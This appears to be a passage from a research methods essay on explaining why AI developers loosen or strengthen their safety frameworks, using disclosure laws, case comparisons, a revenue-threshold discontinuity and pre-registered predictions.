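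Staff may be bound by confidentiality and sometimes by other terms. OpenAI's exit agreements once allowed it to take back vested equity from departing employees who would not promise to avoid criticising it. The company dropped those terms after they became public in May 2024. California's SB 53 now protects employees who work on severe risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the authorities or to certain colleagues. It helps researchers only indirectly, through any investigations that follow, because it was not written for employees who want to give them drafts. People who come forward are also more likely to be unhappy with the company than those who stay quiet.

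Disclosure rules may add the most evidence, because they cover every large developer and keep requiring new documents. SB 53 requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new text and a justification within thirty days. The EU code requires signatories to send the AI Office each update within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. A justification is only another publicly stated reason, but researchers can still use its date and what it leaves out.

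Anthropic's separate compliance framework, for example, was in place before SB 53 took effect. Zhu found that its changelog lists versions going back to December 2025. That makes it less likely that the law led Anthropic to drop its pause pledge. If we raise the likelihood ratio for the separate document from 1.5 to 2.5, the chance that Anthropic would have dropped the pledge without the law rises from 60% to 71%. Anthropic's lawyers could still have planned both documents together, and outsiders cannot read the first three versions because Anthropic has withdrawn them.

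### Combining the methods

With so few companies, qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) is more useful for choosing cases than for finding causes. Most American signatories of the Seoul commitments published a safety framework, and most foreign ones did not. A researcher could therefore trace the decisions of one typical company and one exception from each group, such as Meta (typical) and IBM (exception) among the American companies, and Mistral (typical) and G42 (exception) among the foreign ones.

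G42 collaborated with METR and SaferAI, and this outside help may have made up for a shortage of safety staff. If so, the researcher should find out whether Mistral was ever offered any. Receiving help would be a poor condition to add to the truth table, because a company gets help with writing a framework only after it has decided to write one. An offer of help made before that decision would be a better condition.

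Tracking commitments from version to version allows comparisons that a table of companies does not. In 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks under the same California law and the same federal government. In Zhu's data, Anthropic's version 3.0 loosened, removed or relocated 56 commitments and strengthened four, while Google DeepMind's version 3.1 loosened, removed or relocated six and strengthened ten. A researcher with limited access could use it well by tracing and comparing how these two revisions came about. The researcher should also trace Google DeepMind's previous revision, which weakened 17 commitments and strengthened seven, because the company may have had less left to loosen in 2026.

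Companies in other industries don't have the advisers and the deadline that AI companies share. Companies that manufacture DNA to order are one possible case. Since 2009 some of them have belonged to a voluntary consortium whose members screen orders for dangerous sequences, a cost that competitors outside it can avoid. Like AI developers, they compete for customers while trying to prevent a rare catastrophe. But dangerous sequences are easier to list than an AI model's dangerous abilities, so researchers would need to check whether a finding about one industry holds in the other.

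### The $500 million line

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for large frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. A threshold like this can provide something close to an experiment, which economists call a regression discontinuity design. Companies with revenues of $490 million and $510 million are probably alike in most ways, so if only those above the threshold publish a framework, the law is a likely reason.

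This method needs many companies near the line, and there are very few. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are far above it, and a start-up like Magic is probably far below. Cohere and Mistral may be nearer. Suppose two companies were just above the line and two just below, and only the upper two published. If the law made no difference, that result would still occur one time in six. With three companies on each side, the equivalent result would occur one time in twenty.

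Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has used the same revenue threshold as New York's law, which also complicates the comparison. Companies above the threshold already had to publish a framework, so a difference in 2027 between them and companies below it would reflect both laws. Most of the largest developers published before either law applied, so New York's law can affect only the content of their frameworks.

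Comparing revisions before and after the start date would provide only weak evidence. Companies made nineteen revisions in about three years, so we would expect about three in the first six months of 2027. Some companies will have made their revisions before the start date, and anything else that happens around New Year will affect all the companies at once.

Two narrower comparisons look more promising. The first is across time, since companies that later cross the Act's revenue threshold will do so on different dates. A researcher could check whether a company's lawyers asked for a framework when its finance department first forecast the crossing. The second is between provisions in one document. If a company tightens its promises about reporting incidents, which the Act covers, but doesn't change promises the Act doesn't cover, the law probably influenced the decision.

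### Predictions before the next revisions

Anyone can explain a policy revision after reading it, so researchers can register their predictions by depositing them, with a date, in a public archive before the revision appears. Each prediction should name the version of the policy it starts from. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) lists version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026, and version 2.1 of Meta's renamed policy, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, from October.

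| Explanation | What it predicts for the next revisions | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Companies that have recently lost ground to a rival loosen the most | They loosen no more than the others |
| Imitation | Other companies adopt Anthropic's division between its own commitments and recommendations for the industry | None does so within a year |
| Legal exposure | Precise promises disappear from the documents that the law enforces | They survive there |
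| Learning from experience | Companies mostly rewrite provisions they have already had to apply | They rewrite untested provisions just as often |

The registration also has to specify the coding rules, a closing date, and how to treat a file that a company replaces without changing its version number. Zhu's released codebook would be a reasonable start, ideally applied by human coders who have not seen the predictions. The EU code helps with timing because it requires signatories to assess their frameworks at least every twelve months. A company may assess its framework and change nothing, so "no revision" should be one of the registered outcomes.

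Probabilities make the predictions easier to score. Suppose the imitation explanation implies a 60% chance that another leading company copies Anthropic's division by the end of 2027, and the rival explanations imply 20%. The odds favouring imitation would triple if a company did so and halve if none did.

Five successful predictions of this strength would multiply the odds by 243 if they were independent. If all five concerned a single rewrite at one company, they might together provide little more evidence than one. It would therefore be better to spread them across companies that have different advisers and are unlikely to revise in the same month.
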